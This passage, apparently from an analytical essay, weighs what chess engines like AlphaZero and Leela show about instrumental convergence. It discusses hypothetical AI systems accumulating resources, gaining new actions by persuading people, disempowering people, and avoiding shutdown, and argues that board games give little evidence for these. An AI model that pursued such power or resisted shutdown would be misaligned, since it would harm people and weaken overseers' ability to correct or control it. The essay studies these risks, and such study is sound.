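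Outside games, resources can be converted into one another, as when money buys computing power that earns more money. Chess players also convert resources when they give up a knight for an attack or promote a pawn to a queen, and the piece values implied by AlphaZero's games show that a learning program can find sensible rates of exchange. But material doesn't carry over from one chess game to the next, and it mostly shrinks during a game. The engines are therefore some evidence that training can teach a system what to trade for what, but no evidence about whether it would accumulate resources without limit for purposes it doesn't yet have.

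An AI agent might also gain new kinds of action, for example by writing a tool or persuading someone to help. Board games provide no evidence about this, because the rules define every move before the game begins, including the new moves a pawn gains when it becomes a queen. Turner's original theorem has a similar limit, because it assumes a fixed, finite set of states and actions. Such a model can include options the agent can't yet reach, such as those inside a locked room, but not options that the model's builder left out.

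Board games provide the most evidence about power over opponents, but this evidence is also the most likely to mislead. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order without having taken it from anyone else. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. In chess, the players' interests are completely opposed. In an economy, rivals are also customers and suppliers, and Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might reduce an AI system's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with. An engine never has this disadvantage to weigh, since it gains nothing from an opponent's freedom to move.

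Protecting the king only resembles self-preservation. It keeps the player in the game, but no move on the board can switch the program off or keep it running, and Leela plays again after a loss. To avoid shutdown for instrumental reasons, a system would have to represent that it could be shut down and that this would affect its goal, or have learned from experience that avoiding shutdown led to better results. Chess training provides neither, and it rewards programs for ending the game with a win.
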